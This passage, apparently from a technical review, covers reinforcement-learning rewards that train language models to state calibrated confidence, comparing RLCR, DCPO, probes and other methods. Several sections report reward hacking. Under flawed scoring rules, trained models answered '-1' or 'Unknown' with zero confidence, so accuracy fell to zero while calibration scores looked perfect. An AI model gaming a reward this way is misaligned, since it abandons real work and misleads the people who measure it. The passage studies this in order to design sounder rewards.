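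The condition at zero confidence, $f(0) \ge g(0)$, comes from the best-effort requirement that becoming more accurate never lowers the expected reward. A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. The derivative of this reward is $f(p) - g(p)$, because the terms with $f'$ and $g'$ cancel when honest confidence is optimal. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, the derivative is smallest at $p = 0$, so if it isn't negative there, it isn't negative at any confidence.

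With a Brier penalty of weight $k$, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1 - k$ and a wrong one earns 0. Any weight above 1 therefore fails the test, and RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest that passes. With the logarithmic score, the reward for a right answer falls to minus infinity as confidence approaches zero. The plain RLVR reward passes the version of the test that allows ties, because it doesn't depend on stated confidence.

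A reward that fails the test may still work on questions that the model usually gets right. Tan and colleagues point out that this can make the problem hard to notice, because overall accuracy may rise during training while the model gives up on some questions.

### Experiments in which models gamed the reward

Damani and colleagues built a small task to demonstrate the problem. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right, and report zero confidence. After training with RLCR, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. When trained with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, it answered "−1" almost every time. Its accuracy was 0%, but its ECE and Brier score were both zero, the best possible values.

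Tan and colleagues found the same behavior on ordinary questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA, one of which had two source paragraphs removed per question. The table shows accuracy after training with each of five rewards.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with sources removed: easy, medium, hard | HotpotQA, complete |
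|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA with sources removed, the model lost about 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones under the doubled Brier penalty. It lost more at every difficulty level under the logarithmic score, as expected from that score's higher break-even point. Some replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

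The theory does not predict every result. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero at all three difficulty levels under both of the flawed joint rewards. On the hard BigMath questions, which the model got right about a third of the time, the doubled penalty had almost no effect. Perhaps the model's roughly 95% accuracy on easier BigMath questions kept it attempting the hard ones. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model starts gaming the reward.

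Damani and colleagues saw no gaming when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% with that score and 62.1% with RLCR. However, they trained on questions with missing evidence and tested on questions with complete evidence, so if the model had learned to give up mainly when evidence was missing, that might not have shown up in the test.

The logarithmic score can be made safe by limiting how extreme the stated confidence can be and giving the score less weight. Tan and colleagues multiplied the score by 0.19 and allowed no confidence below about 0.5%. Accuracy then stayed close to that of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

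### Rewards with an abstention threshold

Another way to discourage guessing is to let the model decline. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling it to answer only if it is more than a fraction $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. The expected reward for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected reward of −0.2.

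A single threshold teaches the model only whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and 0.5 for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 50%. When they then told it to always answer and state its confidence, its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for RLVR and 0.03 for RLCR. They also note that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop trying to solve them.

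Varying the threshold during training did not solve this for Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, although it should have. They drew a random threshold for each training question and stated it in the prompt, along with the penalty. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where guessing carries no penalty.

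They then had the model state a confidence and applied the threshold afterward, counting the reply as an answer if the confidence was at least $t$ and as an abstention otherwise. This makes it possible to average the reward over all thresholds at once. If threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, a reply with confidence $c$ earns

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt \quad \text{if right}, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt \quad \text{if wrong}.$$

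The integrals stop at $c$ because the reply counts as an abstention at every higher threshold and earns 0 there. With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, they become

$$f(c) = 2c - c^2 = 1 - (1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2.$$

These are the RLCR rewards. Wu, Liu and colleagues reached the same formula by rescaling the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and then weighting all thresholds equally. The two calculations are equivalent because rescaling multiplies the original reward by $2(1-t)$ before shifting it.

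Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every reward that passes their test, allowing for ties, is a weighted average of threshold rewards plus constants. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. Choosing such a reward therefore means choosing which thresholds matter most. RLCR gives more weight to low thresholds, which suit users who want an answer even if it may be wrong. The correctness-only reward puts all the weight at zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

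### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

Weighting the original threshold rewards equally gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use this formula to evaluate models. A wrong answer with 99% confidence scores −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. A model would score 0 by always stating zero confidence, but all twelve models they tested averaged below 0 on SimpleQA. By this measure, a user would have done better to ignore those models than to rely on their stated confidence.

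Tan and colleagues use the same formula as a training reward. They place it at the underconfident end of a spectrum, with correctness-only training at the overconfident end and RLCR between them. Honest reporting is optimal under every reward on this spectrum, although under the correctness-only reward every other report does equally well. The rewards differ in how they penalize a model for reporting too much or too little confidence. The table shows the resulting loss in expected reward when the true probability is 70%. "Overconfidence-4" is one of a family of rewards that Tan and colleagues designed to fall between correctness-only training and RLCR.

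| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A model that is unsure of its chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by erring toward the mistake with the smaller penalty. Under the equal-weight reward, that means stating lower confidence.

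Tan and colleagues trained three small models with eight rewards from the spectrum and compared the models' average confidence with their accuracy. The models generally became less overconfident as the reward moved toward the underconfident end. The one exception was a Qwen3 model trained on DeepMath, which often answered in an invalid format.

A reward can pass the best-effort test and still lead to lower accuracy. On the easy DeepMath questions, the 3-billion-parameter model was right 33% of the time after training with the equal-weight reward, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for correctness-only training. One possible reason is that the equal-weight reward gives a weak incentive to improve on hard questions. At a 40% chance of success, an extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.010 to the expected reward under correctness-only training, 0.008 under RLCR and 0.005 under equal weights.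 Best effort guarantees that higher accuracy raises the expected reward, but the increase may be too small for the model to improve in training.

### RLCR on the tasks used in training

Damani and colleagues also trained the same Qwen2.5 model with RLCR, on the HotpotQA and mathematics data they had used for RLVR. The model had to reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. The table also includes a classifier they trained separately to evaluate the RLVR model's answers.

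| Training data and test | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| | RLVR with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| | RLCR after imitation stage | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

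On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The RLCR model's confidences spanned the whole range, most often falling between 40% and 80%, instead of being near 100% every time.

Most of RLCR's improvement over RLVR came from lower confidence overall rather than from telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's score of 0.21 is only slightly better, while RLVR's 0.37 is much worse. But RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 means that its stated confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which RLVR's did not.

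On math problems, RLCR matched the classifier's ECE but was worse at separating right from wrong answers. Damani and colleagues noticed that the model's uncertainty analyses were generic and rarely mentioned specific steps. They therefore added an imitation stage before RLCR, using 500 of the base model's solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. This raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other kinds of tasks.

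How much RLCR improves calibration depends on the model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23, so much of the overconfidence remained. AUROC after RLCR was only 0.58 for both models. RLCR's accuracy was within one percentage point of RLVR's for both models.

RLCR uses a different reward from RLVR and also asks the model to write about its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested each trained model on HotpotQA with and without the written analysis.

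| Model | Written analysis | Accuracy | ECE | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| RLVR | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |

The reward affected ECE far more than the analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.28 lower than the RLVR model's, while adding the analysis lowered ECE by 0.03 for RLVR and 0.06 for RLCR. However, the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout training and omitted them only in the test, so the comparison does not show how well it would have learned without them.

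A further experiment suggests that the analyses contain useful information. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from either RLVR outputs or RLCR outputs with the stated confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR outputs. At 7 billion parameters, the two were about equally useful, probably because a larger classifier can detect the weak points in a solution without an analysis.

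### Behavioral calibration on competition mathematics

Wu, Liu and colleagues used the same reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They call the goal behavioral calibration, meaning that a user sets a threshold and the model answers only when its confidence is at least that high. They tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The ECE here is a smoothed version that doesn't depend on bins.

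| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only PPO | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Clipped logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Correctness-only PPO, confidence from the critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, prompted for a confidence | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

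The RLCR reward greatly improved calibration and discrimination without reducing accuracy. If the model declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would correctly choose between answering and declining 78% of the time, compared with 39% after correctness-only training. On AIME 2024, which has easier problems, its smoothed ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.22 after correctness-only training.

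Giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces the logarithmic reward. It passes the test at zero confidence because Wu, Liu and colleagues clip the confidence and scale the reward so that right and wrong answers earn the same reward there.

The small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did. This is evidence that a small model can learn this skill, but it isn't a fair ranking of the two models, because the small model was trained to state its confidence on math problems and GPT-5 was only prompted to.

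The strongest alternative to stated confidence was the critic, a network that PPO already trains to predict the reward from the text so far. The critic minimizes squared error against a reward for correctness, so it is in effect trained on the Brier score. On BeyondAIME, its value at the final token was better calibrated than the written confidence, and it required no confidence reward. On AIME 2024, the written confidence was better calibrated, with a smoothed ECE of 0.03 against the critic's 0.07.

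Wu, Liu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although the verifier checked only the final answer. One version multiplied the step confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution, which can hide overconfidence in the steps. For example, ten steps at 80% each give 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. That is a sensible confidence for a wrong solution, but 80% may be far too high for the faulty step. Another version used the lowest step confidence, so the model could give a solution 11% only by giving at least one step 11%. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the smoothed ECE was 0.26 with the minimum, 0.31 with the product and 0.46 before training.

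A model's confidence can be calibrated without helping to choose among several answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, and states 50% confidence both times. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between the two answers. On BeyondAIME, however, choosing among sampled answers by the confidence the model was trained to state was more accurate than a majority vote.

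### Rewarding calibration alone

Developers can also reward only the model's confidence and leave accuracy to other training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on questions from TriviaQA. The model rated its confidence from 0 to 10. They converted the rating to a probability and used its logarithmic score as the reward. They clipped the probability slightly above 0 and below 1 to avoid infinite penalties, and rescaled the reward to lie between −1 and 1.

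This reward would favor deliberate errors if it applied to the whole reply. To prevent this, Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model answer first and treated that answer as fixed. They then used PPO to train only the confidence that followed, so the model could not improve its score by answering wrongly. Training could still change the answers indirectly, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence.

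Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training substantially improved their model's calibration. Before training, the model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. On the same questions, PPO-M and PPO-C had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36. Agreement between repeated samples, which requires no training, did much better, with an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82.

Damani and colleagues object that rewarding calibration alone can reduce accuracy, since a capable model may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. They tested this with a Brier reward on a model already trained with RLVR. When the reward applied to the whole reply, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero, as it did in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy remained at 62.0% when the reward applied only to the analysis and the confidence. The objection therefore applies to rewards that also train the answer,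 but much less to the procedure in *Rewarding Doubt*.

The restricted version still did worse than RLCR, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning accuracy and calibration together may help with both, although other researchers argue that the two goals conflict during training. Damani and colleagues also suggest that RLVR may have left too little variety in the model's outputs for further training to work well. The comparison does not directly test *Rewarding Doubt*, which started from a model without that extra RLVR stage and used a different scoring rule.

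## Estimating confidence separately from the answer

RLCR uses a single reward to teach a model both to find an answer and to estimate its confidence in that answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these two goals conflict during training and need separate rewards. Other researchers leave the model as it is and add a confidence estimator afterward.

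### The gradient-conflict argument

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters raises some quantity fastest. If the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions, changing the parameters to improve one worsens the other.

Ma and colleagues derive such a conflict for a single question. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\phi$ the confidence in an answer, $c$ the average confidence over all the answers the model might give, and $\ell$ a loss that measures the gap between $c$ and the model's accuracy. The alignment of the two gradients is then

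$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi),$$

where a negative value means conflict. If the model is overconfident, raising $c$ increases the loss, so $\partial \ell/\partial c$ is positive. The covariance is also positive if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right answers more frequent, and since these have higher confidence, average confidence rises when it should fall.

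The derivation holds accuracy fixed in the calibration loss, even though the other gradient changes it. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with 90% confidence in right answers and 80% in wrong ones. Its average confidence is 84%, which is 44 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% and those two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 86%. The model is now 26 points overconfident, but using the old accuracy would put the gap at 46 points.

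This holds generally for a squared loss, $(c-a)^2$, where $a$ is accuracy. If accuracy can change, the alignment becomes

$$2(c-a)\,a(1-a)(1-d),$$

where $d$ is the average confidence in right answers minus the average in wrong ones. Since $d$ can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. Ma and colleagues' own results fit this version better. On five sets of mathematics problems, correctness-only GRPO raised accuracy from 49% to 60% and lowered the ECE of the token probabilities from 0.31 to 0.25, even though the model became more confident.

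The theorem behind RLCR shows that the most accurate answer and an honest confidence together earn the highest reward. This is the best outcome for a model that can choose both freely, but a real model produces them with the same limited set of parameters and learns in small, noisy steps. An update that improves its confidence estimates may therefore still make its answers worse.

GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so a poor confidence estimate can make a correct solution less likely. Under RLCR, for example, a right answer given with 20% confidence earns a reward of 0.36. If the group's average reward is 0.5, the update lowers the probability of the solution along with that of the confidence estimate.

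### Separate rewards within one model

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), addresses this problem. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The algorithm samples eight replies per question and computes two advantages for each. The first depends only on correctness and applies only to the reasoning and answer. The second applies only to the confidence, whose reward is

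$$-\,|\,\text{confidence} - \text{target}\,|.$$

The target is halfway between the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in the group. If two of the eight replies are right, the share is 0.25, and the target is 0.625 for a right reply and 0.125 for a wrong one. The group's share is less noisy than a single result, while the reply's own result helps the model learn to separate good answers from bad ones.

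Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method, once on mathematics and once on programming. The last row uses DCPO's rewards without separating them.

| Method | Mathematics, five sets: accuracy, ECE | LiveCodeBench v5: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only GRPO | 57.4%, 0.37 | 32.0%, 0.39 |
| RLCR | 56.5%, 0.14 | 26.7%, 0.23 |
| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.13 | 31.4%, 0.22 |
| DCPO without separation | 57.3%, 0.26 | not reported |

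DCPO matched the accuracy of the GRPO model, which was right 60.4% of the time on mathematics when the prompt did not ask for a confidence. RLCR was about as well calibrated as DCPO but less accurate. The last row is the most direct evidence for separation, since combining the same rewards lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE.

DCPO's confidence reward uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule because the report that minimizes it is the median of the targets, not their mean. If two of eight replies are right and the model can't distinguish them from the others, it minimizes the error by reporting 12.5%, although each reply has a 25% chance of being right. If six are right, it minimizes the error by reporting 87.5% instead of 75%. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training leads to honest confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward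 they used.

A second team found no gain in accuracy from separation. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, also gave the solution and the confidence separate advantages, but kept the Brier score. They compared each confidence only with others in the group whose answers had the same result, right or wrong. Otherwise a sensible confidence of 60% would score well after a right answer (a penalty of 0.16) and badly after a wrong one (0.36). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, their 7-billion-parameter model was right 75.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.03, compared with 75.0% and 0.04 for RLCR. With a 3-billion-parameter model, separation reduced ECE from 0.06 to 0.03, but accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

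How much a combined reward reduces accuracy therefore seems to depend on the training setup. Pavlenko and colleagues sampled 32 replies per question, as did Damani and colleagues, who also found that RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point. Ma and colleagues sampled eight, which makes each update noisier. That could explain the difference in results, but the models and training data differed too. RLCR's weaker incentive to improve on hard questions may also have contributed. Consistent with this, its largest loss on mathematics in Ma and colleagues' comparison was on the 2024 AIME, where its accuracy was 32.8% against DCPO's 41.6%, although that test has only 30 problems.

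Scoring confidence separately from the answer makes the choice of scoring rule safer. When Pavlenko and colleagues put the logarithmic score into a combined reward, the model often refused to answer and stated very low confidence. When they applied the score only to the confidence, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.7% on MATH-500 with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, although it needed twice as many training steps.

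### Estimators added after training

Developers can avoid any conflict between correctness and calibration by training the model for correctness and using a separate estimator for its confidence. Damani and colleagues compared three such estimators on their RLVR models' answers.

| Estimator | Cost | HotpotQA: AUROC, ECE | Mathematics: AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 7-billion-parameter model trained on right and wrong answers | Graded answers, and training and running another large model | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.78, 0.10 |
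| Linear probe on the last layer's activations | Graded answers and access to activations, but almost no computation | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.13 |
| Average answer-token probability | Access to token probabilities, but no training | 0.72, 0.36 | 0.52, 0.26 |

The second model is the best of the three overall, and on HotpotQA its ECE is not far from RLCR's 0.03. The probe learned roughly how often the model was right on HotpotQA, but little about which answers were right. Its ECE of 0.10 looks almost as good, but its Brier score of 0.24 was slightly worse than the 0.23 it would have scored by stating 63%, the model's overall accuracy, for every answer.

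Other probes have done much better. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted a linear probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using activations from the point where the model had finished reasoning but not yet begun its answer. On new questions from the same dataset, the probe's ECE was 0.015 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. The position and layer may explain some of the difference. Xi and colleagues' probes worked best about 60% to 65% of the way through the network, while Damani and colleagues used the last layer. The tasks and models also differed.

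Studies disagree somewhat about how much a model's activations reveal. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports ECEs below 0.1 and AUROCs above 0.7 for simple probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) concludes that the miscalibration of reasoning models lies in the activations themselves, but its probe read the last token of the question, before the model had started reasoning. An estimate made at that point can only predict whether the model will succeed, whereas Xi and colleagues' probe could draw on the completed reasoning.

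The model can also check its own answer. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) describes asking the model "Is the answer correct?" and using the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. This takes about as much compute as generating ten tokens. Without further training, the confidence is often too high, so the method fine-tunes the model to correct this.

Rescaling takes the least compute of the corrections. Isotonic regression, an alternative to temperature scaling, fits a rising step function from stated confidence to observed accuracy. If answers given at 95% are right 70% of the time and those given at 80% are right 50% of the time, it replaces 95% with 70% and 80% with 50%. Neither method improves discrimination, but either could help calibrate the answer-token probabilities on HotpotQA, which have a good AUROC but a poor ECE.

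Xi and colleagues add that stated confidence may measure the wrong thing, citing a 2026 study by Kumaran in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. They therefore used their probe to teach the model new confidence statements. They sampled 20 replies per question, replaced the confidence in each with the probe's estimate, kept the replies whose wording still fitted the new number, and fine-tuned the base model on them. The ECE of stated confidence on TriviaQA fell from 0.178 to 0.024. Users can read the resulting model's confidence in its replies, without access to its activations.

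A probe can also be part of training. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, interrupted a model's reasoning at several points and had it answer repeatedly from each to estimate its chance of success. A probe predicted that chance, and the model received a bonus when the probe's confidence was higher at promising points than at unpromising ones. The probe's training error was not used to update the model. Averaged over five mathematics sets, accuracy was 61.8% and ECE was 0.09. Adding a probe to an ordinary GRPO model gave similar results, with 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.13. This was better calibrated than RLCR's stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.19 with 61.0% accuracy.

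### Rewarding agreement in meaning

The methods so far attach a confidence number to one answer. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, instead train the model so that agreement among its sampled answers better indicates correctness. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), adds a bonus to the correctness reward. The bonus is the share of other samples that agree in meaning with the answer if it is right, or the share that disagree if it is wrong.

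Suppose the model answers "Paris" four times, "Lyon" three times and "Nice" once, and Paris is right. Each "Paris" agrees with three of the seven other samples and earns a bonus of 0.43. Each "Lyon" disagrees with five and earns 0.71, and "Nice" disagrees with all seven and earns 1. With the correctness reward and a bonus weight of 1, the totals are 1.43, 0.71 and 1. Training then favors the right answer. It discourages the more common wrong answer most, because a mistake repeated across samples looks like something the model knows.

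The bonus alone would give a higher reward to "Nice" than to "Paris". When Yu and colleagues trained with only the bonus, accuracy fell to about 3%. The combined reward can have a milder form of this problem because its bonus weight rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. If one of eight samples is right and the other seven all give different wrong answers, the right one eventually gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 1.2.

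Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the source paragraphs. After training, they measured confidence from 16 samples using semantic entropy, which is low when most samples share a meaning. They converted the entropy $H$ to a confidence of $e^{-H}$, which is 38% for the Paris example. On new HotpotQA questions, CSR had ECEs of 0.10–0.12, compared with 0.25–0.30 for RLVR models measured in the same way. AUROC rose from 0.79–0.84 to 0.87–0.93, while accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than RLVR's.

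CSR also had lower ECEs than RLCR, at 0.18 to 0.24, but RLCR's confidence came from a single answer rather than 16 samples. Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 judgments by another language model. Measuring word overlap can replace these judgments for short answers, but it works less well when the same answer can be worded in many ways.

### Training for several answers at once

Sharpening leads a model to give one answer even when another is almost as likely. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train it to list several different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. For $K$ answers with confidences $q_i$ and results $y_i$, the reward is

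$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - y_i)^2.$$

If answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, the model does best by listing both with those confidences, so it no longer leaves out the less likely answer.

Qwen3-8B was trained to list three answers and compared with three separate samples from an RLCR model. The tests were short programming tasks, HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, and medical diagnosis from brief patient descriptions, where several diagnoses can count as right. Accuracy and ECE are calculated on one answer, which is the first in the list for the three-answer model.

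| Task | One answer per reply: accuracy, ECE, right answers found | Three answers per reply: accuracy, ECE, right answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 55%, 0.02, 0.65 | 43%, 0.01, 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 17%, 0.13, 0.22 | 19%, 0.31, 0.27 |
| Programming | 27%, 0.53, 0.89 | 48%, 0.37, 1.38 |

The three-answer model found more right answers on every task, and on diagnosis it used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was right less often, and its calibration on HotpotQA was much worse. Puri and colleagues found that its three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the list contained the right answer only about 27% of the time. Training did not remove this tendency, even though the reward penalizes it.

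### Voting, deferring and abstaining

Confidence can help choose among several sampled answers. Majority voting picks the most common answer, while confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidence for each answer and picks the highest total. Suppose a model answers a question six times:

| Answer | Stated confidences | Votes | Total confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 3 | 0.90 |
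| 15 | 0.70, 0.60 | 2 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

Majority voting chooses 12, confidence-weighted voting chooses 15, and taking the single most confident reply gives 18. Halving every confidence would change none of these choices. Confidence helps choose the right answer only if right answers get more of it than wrong answers to the same question, and Wu and colleagues pointed out that a calibrated model may still fail at this. For example, choosing the answer that Xi and colleagues' probe scored highest worked only about as well as majority voting, because the probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. Its AUROC was only 0.65 when it compared right and wrong answers to the same question.

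Damani and colleagues found that, on average over seven datasets, weighting votes by RLCR's confidence was more accurate than majority voting or picking the most confident answer. In Wang and colleagues' results, the benefit of weighting was small or absent. Their method's accuracy was 62.7% for a single answer, 73.3% with majority voting and 74.8% with weighted voting. With RLCR, weighting reduced accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5%. For both methods, most of the improvement came from sampling more answers.

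Confidence can also limit the number of samples. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) proposes adding up the confidence in each answer as samples arrive and stopping once the leading answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up.

Deciding when to defer to a person depends more directly on calibration. Suppose a review costs 5 dollars and catches every error, while an uncaught error costs 50 dollars. Using an answer without review costs $50(1-p)$ dollars on average, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, so review is worthwhile when $p$ is below 90%. If a model states 95% for answers that are right 80% of the time, the user skips the review and loses an average of 10 dollars per answer instead of 5. Good discrimination is enough if the reviewer has time for a fixed number of cases and takes those where the model is least confident.

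The same threshold can make a model abstain when nobody is available to check its answer. Developers can choose it from graded examples without trusting the stated percentages. Wang and colleagues used Learn-Then-Test, a procedure that searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. This guarantee applies only if new questions resemble the graded examples. Poor confidence estimates don't invalidate it, but they lead to overly cautious thresholds. On problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, they used the threshold to decide when the model could stop reasoning, and their method needed fewer tokens than GRPO for similar target accuracies. RLCR's stated confidence allowed only coarse control because the model kept repeating a few round numbers.

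## Training on outcomes that are uncertain and arrive late

Most of the rewards described so far were used to train models on questions whose answers were already fixed, such as mathematics problems and trivia. Forecasts are harder to learn from because each has only one outcome, which often arrives months later. Forecasting the true probability still earns the best Brier score on average, but a single outcome gives little information about what that probability was.

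Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. If the event happens, their squared-error penalties are 0.09 and 0.01, so the overconfident forecaster does better by 0.08. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81, and the overconfident forecaster does worse by 0.32. The forecaster who says 70% does better by 0.04 on average, but worse on 70% of events. This average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 84 independent events of this kind.

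Comparable events may be too rare for that. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US presidential elections, which happen every four years and in a different context each time. It also points out that a model can't learn to forecast from events it already knows about, because it can recall the outcome without searching or reasoning. Developers therefore prefer events from after the model's training text ends. If these events have already happened, developers don't have to wait for the outcomes, but the events all come from one short period. A model trained on economic forecasts from a boom may do badly in a recession.

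### How GRPO's normalization causes overconfidence

GRPO, the algorithm used in many of the experiments above, can push a model toward overconfidence even when the reward is a proper score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced this to the step that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

When a model samples several forecasts of one event, the algorithm scores them all against the same outcome. Let $p$ be the event's true probability, and let $r(q,1)$ and $r(q,0)$ be the rewards for a forecast $q$ if the event happens and if it doesn't. The group's average reward is $\mu_1$ or $\mu_0$ in these two cases, and its standard deviation is $\sigma_1$ or $\sigma_0$. In a large group, the forecast's expected advantage is then roughly

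$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\bigl(r(q,1)-\mu_1\bigr) + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\bigl(r(q,0)-\mu_0\bigr).$$

Without the two standard deviations, this expression would be highest at the true probability, because the score is proper. With them, the model trains as if the event had a different probability:

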